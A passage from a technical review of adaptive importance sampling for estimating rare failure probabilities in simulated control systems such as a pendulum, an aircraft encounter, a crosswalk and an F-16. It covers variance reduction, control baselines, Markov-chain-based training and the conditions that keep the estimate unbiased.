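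This is weak evidence against defensive mixtures in general, because the increases are at most about twice their statistical uncertainty and the pendulum is an easy case where the weights were already well behaved. A defensive mixture protects against a proposal that almost never samples some likely failure, and a much smaller nominal share, such as 5%, would still cap the weights at 20. Another change they tried, a learned control baseline, did far more harm, for reasons the next section explains.

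### Disturbances with many dimensions

The pendulum needs only one random number per step. Corso and colleagues report that their early trials with high-dimensional disturbances failed, but give no figures. They suggest that simple Gaussian policies cannot represent the complicated distributions involved.

The weighted update may be just as much to blame. Kroese and colleagues estimated the chance of at least 48 heads in 80 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, about $8.1\times10^{-28}$. The cross-entropy method with rising thresholds gave $3\times10^{-28}$, 63% too low, after 50,000 training samples. They then fitted the same family of proposals to 10,000 samples drawn directly from the failure distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo (a way of sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant factor). This gave $7.96\times10^{-28}$, so the family was adequate and the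 weights had made the first fit unreliable. In similar experiments, the thresholded version became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, while the reliability of the directly fitted version hardly changed.

Longer runs also add dimensions. Delecki and colleagues tested PG-AIS on an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system with six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 random numbers per run, and its mean absolute error was 0.94. Its error was almost as high, at 0.91, in their aircraft-encounter test, which has one disturbance per step and only 40 steps. The training loop can therefore do badly even when the disturbance is low-dimensional.

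## Reducing the variance of the gradient

Each PG-AIS update uses a gradient estimate averaged over a few hundred simulated runs, and this estimate can be so noisy that its direction is close to random. It is noisy because most runs do not fail, and so contribute nothing, and because the runs that do fail have very uneven importance weights. The weights are uneven because each is a product over all time steps.

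Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these causes in the variance of the final estimate. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of the failing runs' weights divided by their mean. The relative variance of a single run is then

$$\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{c^2}{r}.$$

In the three-push example, the fixed push probability of 0.679 gave a relative variance of 1.10. Safe runs contribute 0.32 and uneven weights 0.78. The gradient multiplies the same weights by the score $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta$, so both affect the gradient's variance too.

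At the start of training, the lack of failures is the main source of variance. In the one-step example, where failure means $x > 4$, a batch of 200 runs from the nominal distribution gives a gradient whose standard deviation is about 13 times its average. Once the proposal's mean reaches 3, about 16% of runs fail and this ratio falls to 0.2. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes how the policy gradient gets noisier relative to its signal as critical events become rarer. The rising threshold removes most of this noise by letting a fixed share of runs count as failures, but it does not even out the weights.

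### How the weights grow with the horizon

Suppose each disturbance is a standard normal number under $p$, and the proposal shifts its mean by $m$. One time step then contributes the ratio $e^{-mx + m^2/2}$ to the weight. Under the proposal, this ratio averages 1 and its square averages $e^{m^2}$. The steps are independent, so over $T$ steps the averages multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[w^2] = e^{m^2 T}.$$

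| Steps $T$ | Mean squared weight, $m = 0.1$ | Mean squared weight, $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 148 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | $7\times10^{10}$ |
| 200 | 7.4 | $5\times10^{21}$ |

If the proposal shifts several disturbances at every step, the exponent grows in proportion to their number.

The expected weight is 1 in every row, but the average over a sample is soon unlikely to be near 1. With $m = 0.5$ and 200 steps, the median weight is about $10^{-11}$, and half of the expected weight comes from runs that occur about once in $10^{12}$ draws. In a batch of 200 runs, the largest weight is typically five or six times the next largest, so an update based on those weights depends mostly on one run.

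This calculation covers all runs, but only failing runs enter the gradient. Among failing runs, the growth applies in full to pushes that have no bearing on the failure, while pushes that cause the failure do much less harm. Suppose a run fails when the sum of its disturbances exceeds $4\sqrt{T}$. A shift of $4/\sqrt{T}$ per step is then enough, and the weight depends only on the sum, so the problem is exactly as hard as the one-step example for any horizon. The mean squared weight is still $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, but the relative variance of the estimate is only 4.5 because the enormous weights occur in safe runs.

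A long horizon is therefore a problem mainly when the proposal keeps departing from the nominal distribution at steps where doing so does not make failure more likely. A state-dependent policy can learn to avoid these departures, and under the ideal policy the variation in the likelihood ratios cancels completely. Early in training, however, the policy has not yet learned which steps matter.

### Control baselines

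The usual way to steady a policy gradient in reinforcement learning is to subtract a control baseline $b(s_t)$ from the outcome of the run. It may depend on the state but not on the disturbance that the policy picks there. For the forward divergence, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q_\theta) = -\frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(I(\tau)\,w(\tau) - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

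The subtraction does not change the average. To see this, hold $s_t$ fixed and average the new term over the disturbances that the proposal could choose:

$$\sum_x q_\theta(x \mid s_t)\,b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_x q_\theta(x \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

At the ideal proposal, every run has $I\,w = \mu$, so a control baseline of $b = \mu$ makes the bracket zero and removes all of the noise. Away from the ideal, a good baseline lowers the variance modestly, and a bad one raises it by far more. In the one-step example with the proposal's mean at 3, the best constant baseline is about $4.9\times10^{-5}$, and it lowers the variance of the sampled gradient by 20%. A baseline of $3\times10^{-4}$ multiplies that variance by 6, and one of 0.001 multiplies it by 75.

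Corso and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the baseline, and it made every variant of PG-AIS worse. The table gives mean absolute relative errors on the pendulum.

| Torques | Proposals | No control baseline | Learned control baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 0.22 ± 0.22 | 0.88 ± 0.75 |
| Five | 2 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.46 ± 0.26 |
| Five | 4 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.27 |
| Continuous | 1 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
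| Continuous | 2 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.93 ± 0.14 |
| Continuous | 4 | 0.14 ± 0.23 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

With continuous torques, the errors are close to 1 and vary little, so the estimated failure probability must have been near zero in nearly every trial. These errors are larger than the error of about 0.75 expected from plain counting with the same number of runs.

Their explanation is that the baseline has to output very small numbers, which a neural network may represent badly, and a badly fitted baseline adds variance. The settings they list support this. Adam can change each parameter, including the constant added to the network's output, by about $3\times10^{-4}$ per step, so a single step can move the baseline by 15 times the pendulum's failure probability. They also pre-trained their value functions to output 0.1. If this included the baseline network, its initial output was about 5,000 times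 the value needed by the end of training. The rising threshold also makes the baseline harder to fit, because the correct baseline shrinks as the definition of failure tightens.

Liu and Feng's theorem shows why an oversized baseline increases the variance so much. Suppose only a small share of samples contributes to the average gradient, while the others have gradients of similar size that average to zero. Including the others then multiplies the variance by at least one over that share. Liu and Feng therefore recommend training on critical events alone, as a later section on a full-scale driving test describes. In PG-AIS without a baseline, safe runs contribute exact zeros, so they don't cause this increase. With a baseline, each safe run contributes $-b(s_t)$ times its score at every step, which is zero only on average.

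### An error in the baseline equation

The equation that Corso and colleagues give for the baseline also contains a mistake. It treats two quantities as equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[I(\tau) \mid s_t] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I(\tau)\,w(\tau) \mid s_t].$$

The expression on the left is $v(s_t)$, the probability of failing from the current state under nominal conditions. The one on the right also contains the weight that the run accumulated before reaching that state. Write $w_{<t}$ for the product of the ratios before step $t$, and $w_{\ge t}$ for the product from step $t$ onwards. Averaging $I\,w_{\ge t}$ over everything that can happen after $s_t$ gives $v(s_t)$, so

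$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I\,w \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[w_{<t} \mid s_t]\;v(s_t) = \frac{p_t(s_t)}{q_t(s_t)}\,v(s_t),$$

where $p_t(s)$ and $q_t(s)$ are the probabilities of being in state $s$ at step $t$ under the nominal distribution and under the proposal. The two expressions agree at the start of a run but generally not afterwards.

In the three-push example, $I\,w$ is 0.028 for every run under the ideal policy, so the correct baseline is 0.028 in every state. But after two pushes the rod has fallen and $v = 1$, so a programmer who used $v$ as the baseline would subtract a number 36 times too large. The gradient would still be right on average, because the proof above holds for any function of the state, but it would be much noisier.

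This mistake probably did not cause the poor results. The loss function that Corso and colleagues give for the baseline network compares its output with $I\,w$ for the whole run, including the earlier weight, so the training target was correct. Their remark that all the baseline values are below the failure rate also cannot be exactly right. The correct values average $\mu$ over the states that the proposal visits at any given step, so they cannot all be below $\mu$.

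They advise against a baseline, except perhaps where the simulator has a lot of randomness that the disturbances don't control, but their experiment tested only a learned baseline. The average of $I\,w$ over the other runs in the batch is simpler, since it needs no network and automatically has the right scale. It leaves the gradient unbiased because it doesn't depend on the run from which it is subtracted. In the one-step example it would cut the variance by only about 17%.

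### Reward-to-go and the past weight

Another standard way to reduce variance is reward-to-go, which leaves out the rewards that came before an action when computing that action's gradient. An ordinary return is a sum of rewards, and an action cannot change the earlier ones, so they add only noise to its gradient.

The proof that past rewards can be dropped from the policy gradient relies on rewards being added together. It does not apply to failure estimation, where the past enters as a factor, $w_{<t}$, multiplying a quantity that depends on the current disturbance.

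In the three-push example with a fixed push probability, training with full weights settles at a probability of 0.679. If we replace $w$ with $w_{\ge t}$ at each step, training settles at about 0.403, and the relative variance of the final estimate rises from 1.10 to 2.22. The past weight corrects for how often the proposal visits each state. Without it, the state in which the rod has already fallen counts far too much, because the proposal reaches that state by the third step in about 16% of runs, compared with 1% under nominal conditions. The best push probability in that state is only 0.1, which pulls the shared push probability down.

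A policy that can choose a separate push probability in every state would not have this problem, because dropping $w_{<t}$ changes how much each state counts in training but not the best push probability in that state. A large neural network is closer to such a policy than a fixed probability is, so dropping $w_{<t}$ may be tolerable for the network. It still reduces the variance little at the earliest steps, because $w_{\ge t}$ at the first step is the whole weight.

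### Learning the future part of the weight

The future part of the weight has a more useful replacement. Once the run has reached $s_{t+1}$, the average of $I\,w_{\ge t+1}$ over possible continuations is $v(s_{t+1})$. Substituting it gives

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q_\theta) = -\frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{<t}\;\frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)}\;v(s_{t+1})\;\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

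This is exact if $v$ is exact. The noise from future ratios disappears, and the tester no longer has to wait for a failure because $v$ gives a graded signal at every step. In practice the tester has to learn $v$, so the method replaces the noise with the learned function's error. That error can weaken the proposal but does not bias the final estimate.

Corso and colleagues built their second algorithm, value-based adaptive importance sampling (VB-AIS), on this idea. A network learns $Q(s,x)$, the probability that the system fails if disturbance $x$ occurs in state $s$ and later disturbances follow the nominal distribution. At the end of a run, the training target is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't. At earlier steps, the target is the average predicted failure probability at the next state, weighted by the nominal distribution of disturbances. A slowly updated copy of the network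 supplies these predictions, as in deep Q-learning.

With five torques, VB-AIS needs no separate policy because it computes the ideal formula directly, multiplying each torque's nominal probability by $Q$ and rescaling. With continuous torques, it fits a normal distribution to that formula at the states it has visited. The printed sample version of this update omits the minus sign in the line above it, which implementers need to restore. VB-AIS updates after every 20 runs, compared with 200 for PG-AIS, and stores old runs in a replay buffer to learn from them repeatedly.

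Despite this, VB-AIS had a higher mean absolute error than PG-AIS without a control baseline in all six comparisons. With one, two and four proposals, its errors were 0.43, 0.35 and 0.37 for five torques, and 0.56, 0.30 and 0.34 for continuous torques. The paper describes VB-AIS as an improvement on the cross-entropy method, which is true for five torques but not for continuous torques.

The researchers suspect that the replay buffer prevented the proposals from specialising in different failure modes. The loss function may also be responsible, because it penalises the squared error of a probability that can range from about $10^{-5}$ to 1. Mistaking $10^{-4}$ for $10^{-5}$ barely increases this loss, but the proposal depends on such ratios. Learning the logarithm of the failure probability, as Du and colleagues do for molecular systems, would make the loss sensitive to relative errors in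 small values. VB-AIS also still multiplies its training losses by the weight accumulated so far, so the original problem would return in longer runs.

In principle, the past weight $w_{<t}$ can also be replaced by its average for a given state, since only that average matters. The baseline calculation above showed that this average is $p_t(s_t)/q_t(s_t)$. This ratio is the same for all histories that lead to the same state, so it varies less than $w_{<t}$. The benefit is greatest when the effects of early disturbances fade, as when a car recovers from a swerve.

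Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, learned a ratio of this kind to estimate the long-run probability that the total queue exceeds a limit in a system with two servers in series. Many different paths lead to an overflow, and for some arrival and service rates the product of ratios becomes extremely large on some of them, whatever simulated rates are chosen. They trained a network on pairs of successive states so that the ratio at one state, multiplied by the ratio for the next transition, agrees on average with the ratio at the following state. Their method had lower mean squared errors than conventional importance sampling. They used the learned ratio in the estimate itself, where its errors cause bias. A failure test could instead use the learned ratio only in training, although nobody seems to have combined this method with PG-AIS. The ratio would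 also need to depend on time, because a test run has a fixed length.

### Letting a Markov chain do the weighting

Delecki and colleagues removed the weights from the gradient. Their algorithm, State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS), still minimises the forward divergence, but it trains on runs that are already in roughly the right proportions, so each run can count equally.

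To get such runs, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. SPAIS keeps $N$ chains, each holding one simulated run. The target for these chains is a smoothed version of $q^*$, in which the S-shaped curve $P_\beta(f(\tau) - \gamma)$ described earlier replaces the failure indicator. With a hard indicator, nearly all new runs would have zero probability under the target, and the chains could not move towards failure. Each training round works as follows:

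1. Draw one new run $\tau'$ per chain from the current proposal, and store its score and ordinary importance weight for the final estimate.
2. Compute a smoothed weight, $\tilde w(\tau') = p(\tau')\,P_\beta(f(\tau')-\gamma)/q_\theta(\tau')$.
3. Replace the chain's current run $\tau$ with probability $\min\big(1,\, \tilde w(\tau')/\tilde w(\tau)\big)$, and otherwise keep it.
4. Take a gradient step that makes all the runs now held by the chains more likely, without weighting them.

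In the one-step example with the proposal's mean at 1, suppose a chain holds $x = 2.2$ and the new sample is 2.8. The ordinary weight of the new sample is about half that of the old one, but with $\beta = 0.01$ the smoothed indicator is $e^{60}$ times larger, so the chain always accepts. It would practically never move back. Once a chain holds a failure, acceptance depends almost entirely on the ordinary weights. For example, a chain holding 4.1 would accept 4.5 with probability 0.67. While its runs are far from failure, each chain therefore keeps the most dangerous one so far, and among failures it stays longer on those that the proposal produces too rarely.

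The unweighted fit works only because of the accept-or-reject step. Yang and colleagues tried fitting a proposal to its highest-scoring samples without weights or that step. The proposal concentrated on the samples it had already seen, and the method severely underestimated the failure probability. The method doesn't use $p$, so it cannot keep failures in their real proportions.

SPAIS also limits the influence of a run with a very large weight. Such a run can occupy only its own chain, whereas in PG-AIS it can determine nearly the whole update. But a chain that holds a run with 1,000 times the typical weight accepts only about one new run in 1,000, so it keeps training the policy on the same run.

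The pseudocode makes this sticking worse than necessary because it compares the new run's weight with the weight the held run had when it was first drawn. The acceptance formula requires the held run's weight under the current proposal, which usually falls as the policy learns to produce such runs. Recomputing that weight takes one pass through the network and no new simulation.

### SPAIS and PG-AIS on four systems

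Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on the continuous pendulum and three larger systems:

- In the crosswalk test, a car approaches a pedestrian. The disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration in two dimensions and errors in the position and speed that the car perceives. The car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula that Warner and colleagues class among the simpler academic planners.
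- In the aircraft encounter, a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot while the proposal controls the vertical speed of an intruding aircraft.
- In the F-16 test, the aircraft starts at 578 feet, pitched down 27 degrees and rolled 22 degrees. Its ground-collision system must level the wings and pull up, while the proposal disturbs the measured orientation and rotation rates.

Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table shows the mean absolute relative error, and for PG-AIS also the mean signed error.

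| System | Steps | Random numbers per run | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | PG-AIS, signed | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −0.41 | 0.06 |
| Aircraft encounter | 40 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0.18 |
| Crosswalk | 100 | 500 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.09 |
| F-16 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.94 | −0.91 | 0.09 |

SPAIS had the lowest error on every system. Its margin over the cross-entropy method in the aircraft encounter is within the noise, but its other margins are clear. The reference probabilities come from $10^7$ Monte Carlo runs and are uncertain by 4% to 7%, which is about as large as the pendulum error and roughly half the errors on the crosswalk and the F-16.

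The learned proposals also make physical sense. On the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre. In the aircraft encounter, it sent the intruder both above and below the other aircraft, while the cross-entropy proposal mostly sampled paths below.

PG-AIS performed very badly on the two aircraft systems, worse than Monte Carlo, which doesn't train a proposal. A signed error of −0.91 means that PG-AIS's average estimate was 9% of the true value. With so few failures, Monte Carlo's measured errors depend on chance, but their theoretical values are about 0.73 for the encounter and 0.44 for the F-16.

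The comparison may have put PG-AIS at a disadvantage. The paper doesn't give the number of proposals it used, but there was probably only one, because the pendulum error is close to the original single-proposal result. This matters for the pendulum, and perhaps for the encounter, where collisions can happen from above or below. Missing one of two equal failure modes would explain an error of about −0.5, but not −0.91, so adding proposals would probably not have been enough to make PG-AIS accurate there.

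The figures also do not establish that the horizon alone caused the failures. Delecki and colleagues attribute PG-AIS's difficulties to high variance with long horizons and many disturbances. That fits the F-16 results, but PG-AIS did much better on the crosswalk, which has 100 steps and five disturbances per step, than on the encounter, which has 40 steps and one disturbance per step. SPAIS also differs from PG-AIS in its smoothed indicator, its chains and its unweighted fit, and Delecki and colleagues report no experiment that changes these one at a time.

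The spread printed for PG-AIS's absolute error on the F-16, 0.94 ± 0.58, is also wrong. The signed and absolute means together imply that almost every trial gave an underestimate, whose error cannot exceed 1. With an average of 0.94, the standard deviation could then be at most about 0.25. SPAIS's figures for the same system are consistent with each other, so its low error stands, but the exact size of its lead over PG-AIS is less certain.

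### Later work on avoiding the weights

Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, removed importance weights from the final estimate as well. They had used the weights in their earlier method and found that the variance could be large enough to push an estimated probability above 1. In the new method, reinforcement learning finds a highly likely failing run, and a Markov chain starts from it. To get the failure probability, they define a continuous series of distributions leading from $p$ to $q^*$, run a chain on many of them, and combine the results into an estimate of $\log\mu$.

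For a drone whose altitude drifts at random, the true failure probability was $9.9\times10^{-12}$. With about 10 million simulated runs, the method estimated $8.6\times10^{-12}$, uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 either way. Simply counting failures would take around $3\times10^{11}$ runs for similar precision. But this test has only five time steps, and the other example, a hovering multirotor, has no reported failure probability to check. The method has therefore not yet been shown to cope with the long horizons that motivated it.

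Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against weighted gradients. They estimated how often a language model produces a rare word fragment, or token. The choice of the next token corresponds to the disturbance, and an altered copy of the model is the proposal. They first trained this proposal with a rising threshold and weighted gradient steps, much as PG-AIS does. One target token had a probability of $1.8\times10^{-6}$ of appearing in a ten-token text. After training on 300 batches of 128 texts, the proposal produced this token in one of 64,000 new samples. When they used their own method, Iterative Unalignment, with the same number of training texts, the proposal produced it in 31% of samples.

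Iterative Unalignment replaces the weighted gradient with two much less noisy terms. One raises the probability of the target token at every step, whether or not the token appears, so texts without it still provide a training signal. The other penalises the divergence between the proposal and the original model, summed over steps. This sum grows far more slowly with the number of steps than the mean squared importance weight, because the weight is a product of per-step ratios. In the normal example with $m = 0.5$, going from 20 to 200 steps raises the total divergence from 2.5 to 25 and the mean squared weight from 148 to $5\times10^{21}$. Importance weights are still used in the final estimate, but during training they only adjust the strength of the penalty.

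The method still worked well as texts got longer, with no sign of the explosive growth in the table above. For tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, it needed about 350 samples for texts of ten tokens, 255 for thirty and 1,100 for fifty to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain counting needed around 80 to 90 million. However, a factor of ten is a loose standard for safety work, and the method's sample counts exclude the 38,400 training texts.

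Adapting this to a controller would require some knowledge of what causes its failures. The penalty is easy to compute for any proposal policy, since the tester knows both $p$ and $q_\theta$. The term that encourages failure is harder to obtain, because it has to be a differentiable function of the proposal's probabilities, and a black-box simulator doesn't provide one. A tester could reward disturbances that seem necessary for a crash, such as hard braking by the car in front. Yang and colleagues warn that if such a signal leaves out some failure modes, the penalty cannot recover them.

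## Keeping the weighted estimate unbiased

PG-AIS, SPAIS and Iterative Unalignment train their proposals differently, but all three estimate the failure rate by averaging weighted failures. An estimate is unbiased if its average over endless repetitions of the whole experiment would equal the true value. The weighted average is unbiased under mild conditions, however badly the training went. Some changes that look like improvements make it biased, and even an unbiased estimate can be wrong in nearly every run.

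### The proof for a single proposal

Fix the parameters $\theta$ and draw one run from $q_\theta$. With $I(\tau)$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I(\tau)\,w(\tau)] = \int_{q_\theta(\tau)>0} I(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q_\theta(\tau)}\,q_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \int_{q_\theta(\tau)>0} I(\tau)\,p(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The proposal's density cancels, which leaves the nominal probability of all the failing runs that the proposal can generate. This equals $\mu$ if $q_\theta$ gives positive probability to every failing run that $p$ allows. Otherwise, the expected estimate is too low by the nominal probability of the failing runs that $q_\theta$ can't generate. Averaging over $N$ runs doesn't change the expected value.

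The condition applies only to runs that fail, so the ideal proposal meets it without ever generating a safe run. Most policy networks meet it automatically, because a normal distribution gives every torque a positive density and a softmax layer gives every discrete disturbance a positive probability, whatever the network has learned.

### Pooling runs from every round

In PG-AIS the parameters change after every 200 runs, and they depend on how earlier runs turned out. Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters in round $k$, $\hat\mu_k$ the weighted average of that round's runs, and $H_{k-1}$ everything that happened before the round began. Once we know $H_{k-1}$, $\theta_k$ is a fixed set of numbers and the new runs are fresh draws from $q_{\theta_k}$, so the proof above applies:

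$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k \mid H_{k-1}] = \mu .$$

This holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average over histories. If the tester sets the number of rounds $K$ in advance, then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\mu_k\right] = \mu .$$

The rounds' errors are uncorrelated even though the rounds are not independent, because the expected error in a later round is zero whatever happened in an earlier one. The variance of the pooled estimate is therefore the sum of the rounds' variances divided by $K^2$.

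Each run must keep the weight it had when it was drawn, as it does in both PG-AIS and SPAIS. SPAIS also stores every new run before its Markov chains accept or reject it. Keeping only the accepted runs would favour dangerous ones, and the proof that the estimate is unbiased would no longer hold. The proof would also fail if the simulator restarted its random-number generator from the same seed each round, because each round needs new random draws.

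Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, propose weighting round $k$ in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ instead of weighting all rounds equally. They prove that if the variance of round $k$'s estimate falls like $k^{-y}$ for some $y$ between 0 and 1, the combined estimate has at most 9/8 of the lowest achievable variance. Rare-event training can improve much faster than that at first, but the rule still helps. If the first 25 of 250 rounds contain no failures, the typical shortfall is about 3%, compared with 10% under equal weighting.

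Weighting each round by its apparent precision can bias the estimate. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Estimation in Structured Domains* (2013) explains that a round's estimate and its measured variance come from the same runs, so the weight depends on the result. A round with no failures has a measured variance of zero and would get all the weight. A tester can decide beforehand to leave out the first 50 rounds, but leaving out rounds because they contained no failures pushes the estimate up.

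### Changes that introduce bias

Capping large weights is a popular way to steady an estimate, but it can only lower the expected value. In the three-push example, the fixed push probability of 0.679 gives each run with exactly two pushes a weight of 0.0608. A cap of 0.05 lowers the expected estimate from 0.028 to about 0.023, and more runs make the tester more confident in this wrong value. Capping is less of a problem in training, because in failure estimation a biased gradient would make the proposal worse but leave the estimate of $\mu$ unbiased. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues, 2025) shrinks large weights in a gradient estimate and then has to control the bias this adds.

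Another common adjustment divides the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights, safe runs included, instead of by $N$. This relies on the weights averaging 1 in expectation, so it works only if the proposal also covers the safe runs, which a good proposal for failures avoids. Under the ideal proposal, every run fails, so the two sums are identical and the estimated failure probability is 1. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, tested the adjustment on the 1% chance that a standard normal number exceeds 2.326, with 40 samples from a proposal centred on that threshold. Normalising raised the mean squared error about 60-fold, which made it worse than plain counting. Hesterberg recommends the unnormalised average for small probabilities.

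The number of runs must not depend on the results either. Suppose a batch of plain Monte Carlo runs contains one failure on average, so 37% of batches contain none. If the first batch contains no failures, a tester decides that the estimate has settled at zero and stops. Otherwise, the tester runs a second batch and averages the two. The expected estimate is $0.82\mu$, because the second batch can lower a high first result but never gets the chance to raise a first result of zero. Stopping after the first batch only if it contains a failure gives an expected estimate of $1.18\mu$.

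The least obvious mistake is to weight a run by a mixture that includes proposals trained on that run. PG-AIS can safely weight a run by the mixture of its $M$ proposals, because all $M$ were fixed before the round began. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) reweights every past run by the mixture of all the proposals used so far, including those trained on that run. This often makes the estimate more stable, but the proof that it is unbiased no longer holds.

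The toy example shows why. The rod falls if and only if a gust arrives, which has a nominal probability of 0.001. Round 1 is a single run with a gust probability of 0.5. If the rod falls, training raises the gust probability to 0.9 for round 2, which is also a single run. If it doesn't fall, the gust probability stays at 0.5.

| First run | Gust probability in round 2 | Expected estimate, original weights | Expected estimate, mixture weights |
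|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.9 | 0.00150 | 0.00136 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |
| Average | | 0.00100 | 0.00093 |

The mixture estimate is 7% too low on average because finding a failure makes the next proposal produce more failures like it, which then lowers the weight of the failure already found.

The bias usually shrinks as batches grow, because each run then has less influence on the next proposal. Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, prove that the estimate converges to the true value in a modified scheme that learns each proposal from the latest round only and applies the mixture weights once, at the end. Their proof requires batches that keep growing and an explicit formula for the best parameters, and PG-AIS has neither. Lin, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance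 Sampling*, show that the bias from reusing old runs to estimate gradients eventually becomes negligible. Montenegro and colleagues prove that reuse can greatly reduce the number of runs that ordinary policy-gradient training needs. It therefore makes sense to reuse old runs for training, but not to reweight them this way for the final estimate.

Finally, some policies cannot produce every disturbance. Reinforcement-learning software often limits actions to a fixed range, while a Gaussian nominal distribution is unbounded. In the one-step example, where failure means $x > 4$, a proposal that never exceeds 4.5 misses about 11% of the failure probability. Original weights require every round's proposal to cover all the failures, but mixture weights only require each failure to have positive probability under at least one proposal in the mixture.

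A simple way to avoid the stopping and mixture problems is to freeze the proposals after training and draw a fixed number of new runs for the estimate. The tester may then stop training at any time, pick the proposal from the best-looking round or combine several, because none of these choices depends on the new runs, but the training runs no longer count towards the estimate.

### Why rough training does no harm

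The provisional threshold $\gamma_k$ treats near misses as failures, but this does not inflate the estimate. The provisional threshold affects only the choice of the next parameters, and the proof holds for any parameters. The final average uses the real threshold $\gamma$. Using $\gamma_k$ there by mistake would count runs that never failed as failures.

For the same reason, a noisy or biased gradient, or even one with the wrong sign, leaves the estimate's expected value at $\mu$, though it can make the variance enormous.

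### An unbiased estimate that is nearly always wrong

Suppose a system has two failure modes, each with nominal probability $10^{-5}$, so $\mu = 2\times10^{-5}$. The proposal produces the first mode in half its runs and the second with probability $10^{-7}$. Within each mode, it generates runs in their nominal proportions, so every failure of the first kind has weight $10^{-5}/0.5 = 2\times10^{-5}$ and every failure of the second kind has weight $10^{-5}/10^{-7} = 100$.

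In 50,000 runs, the second mode appears 0.005 times on average, so 99.5% of experiments miss it completely. The estimate is then about $10^{-5}$, half the truth. In the other 0.5%, a single run of weight 100 adds $100/50{,}000 = 0.002$, which is 100 times the true value. The average over all experiments is still correct:

$$0.995 \times 0.5\mu + 0.005 \times 100.5\mu \approx \mu .$$

A tester who misses the second mode can't tell from the spread of the results, because the measured relative standard error is only about 0.4%. The true relative variance of a single run is 2.5 million, compared with 50,000 for plain Monte Carlo, so this proposal is 50 times less efficient. Repeating the experiment doesn't help much, because there is a 95% chance that ten independent repetitions would all miss the second mode and give nearly the same wrong estimate.

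The single-proposal result on the continuous pendulum, a signed error of $-0.51 \pm 0.02$, looks like an example of this. Corso and colleagues call the average error the "empirical bias", which describes the error a user would typically see. It isn't evidence that the estimator is statistically biased, because ten trials would almost certainly not include one of the rare, huge overestimates that balance the average. Delecki and colleagues similarly write that covering all the failures helps keep the estimate unbiased. Their normal policies meet the condition for unbiasedness anyway, so the benefit of coverage is that a typical estimate is close to the true value.

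Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version. Failure means $x \ge \gamma$ or $x \le -k\gamma$ for a standard normal $x$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on $\gamma$. The true relative variance grows exponentially with $\gamma$. But unless the number of runs does too, the estimate settles at the probability of $x \ge \gamma$ alone, with a small measured error. When $k < 1$, the missed region is the more likely of the two. With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.9$, for example, the estimate settles at about a sixth of the true value.

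Missing a region isn't always serious. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers two distant regions, one more likely than the other, and argues that judging a proposal by its variance can be too strict. If we set $k = 1.5$ in the example above, the missed region holds only 0.003% of the failure probability. The relative variance is about $2\times10^{14}$, but practically every estimate would be fine. Someone testing a black box can't rely on this, because they don't know how likely the missed failures are, so they need other ways to look for them.

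### Defensive mixtures

A defensive mixture limits how large a weight can get. Before each run, the tester picks the nominal distribution with probability $\varepsilon$ and the trained proposal otherwise, then uses the chosen one for the whole run. As with several trained proposals, the weight compares $p$ with the whole mixture:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{\varepsilon\,p(\tau) + (1-\varepsilon)\,q_\theta(\tau)} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

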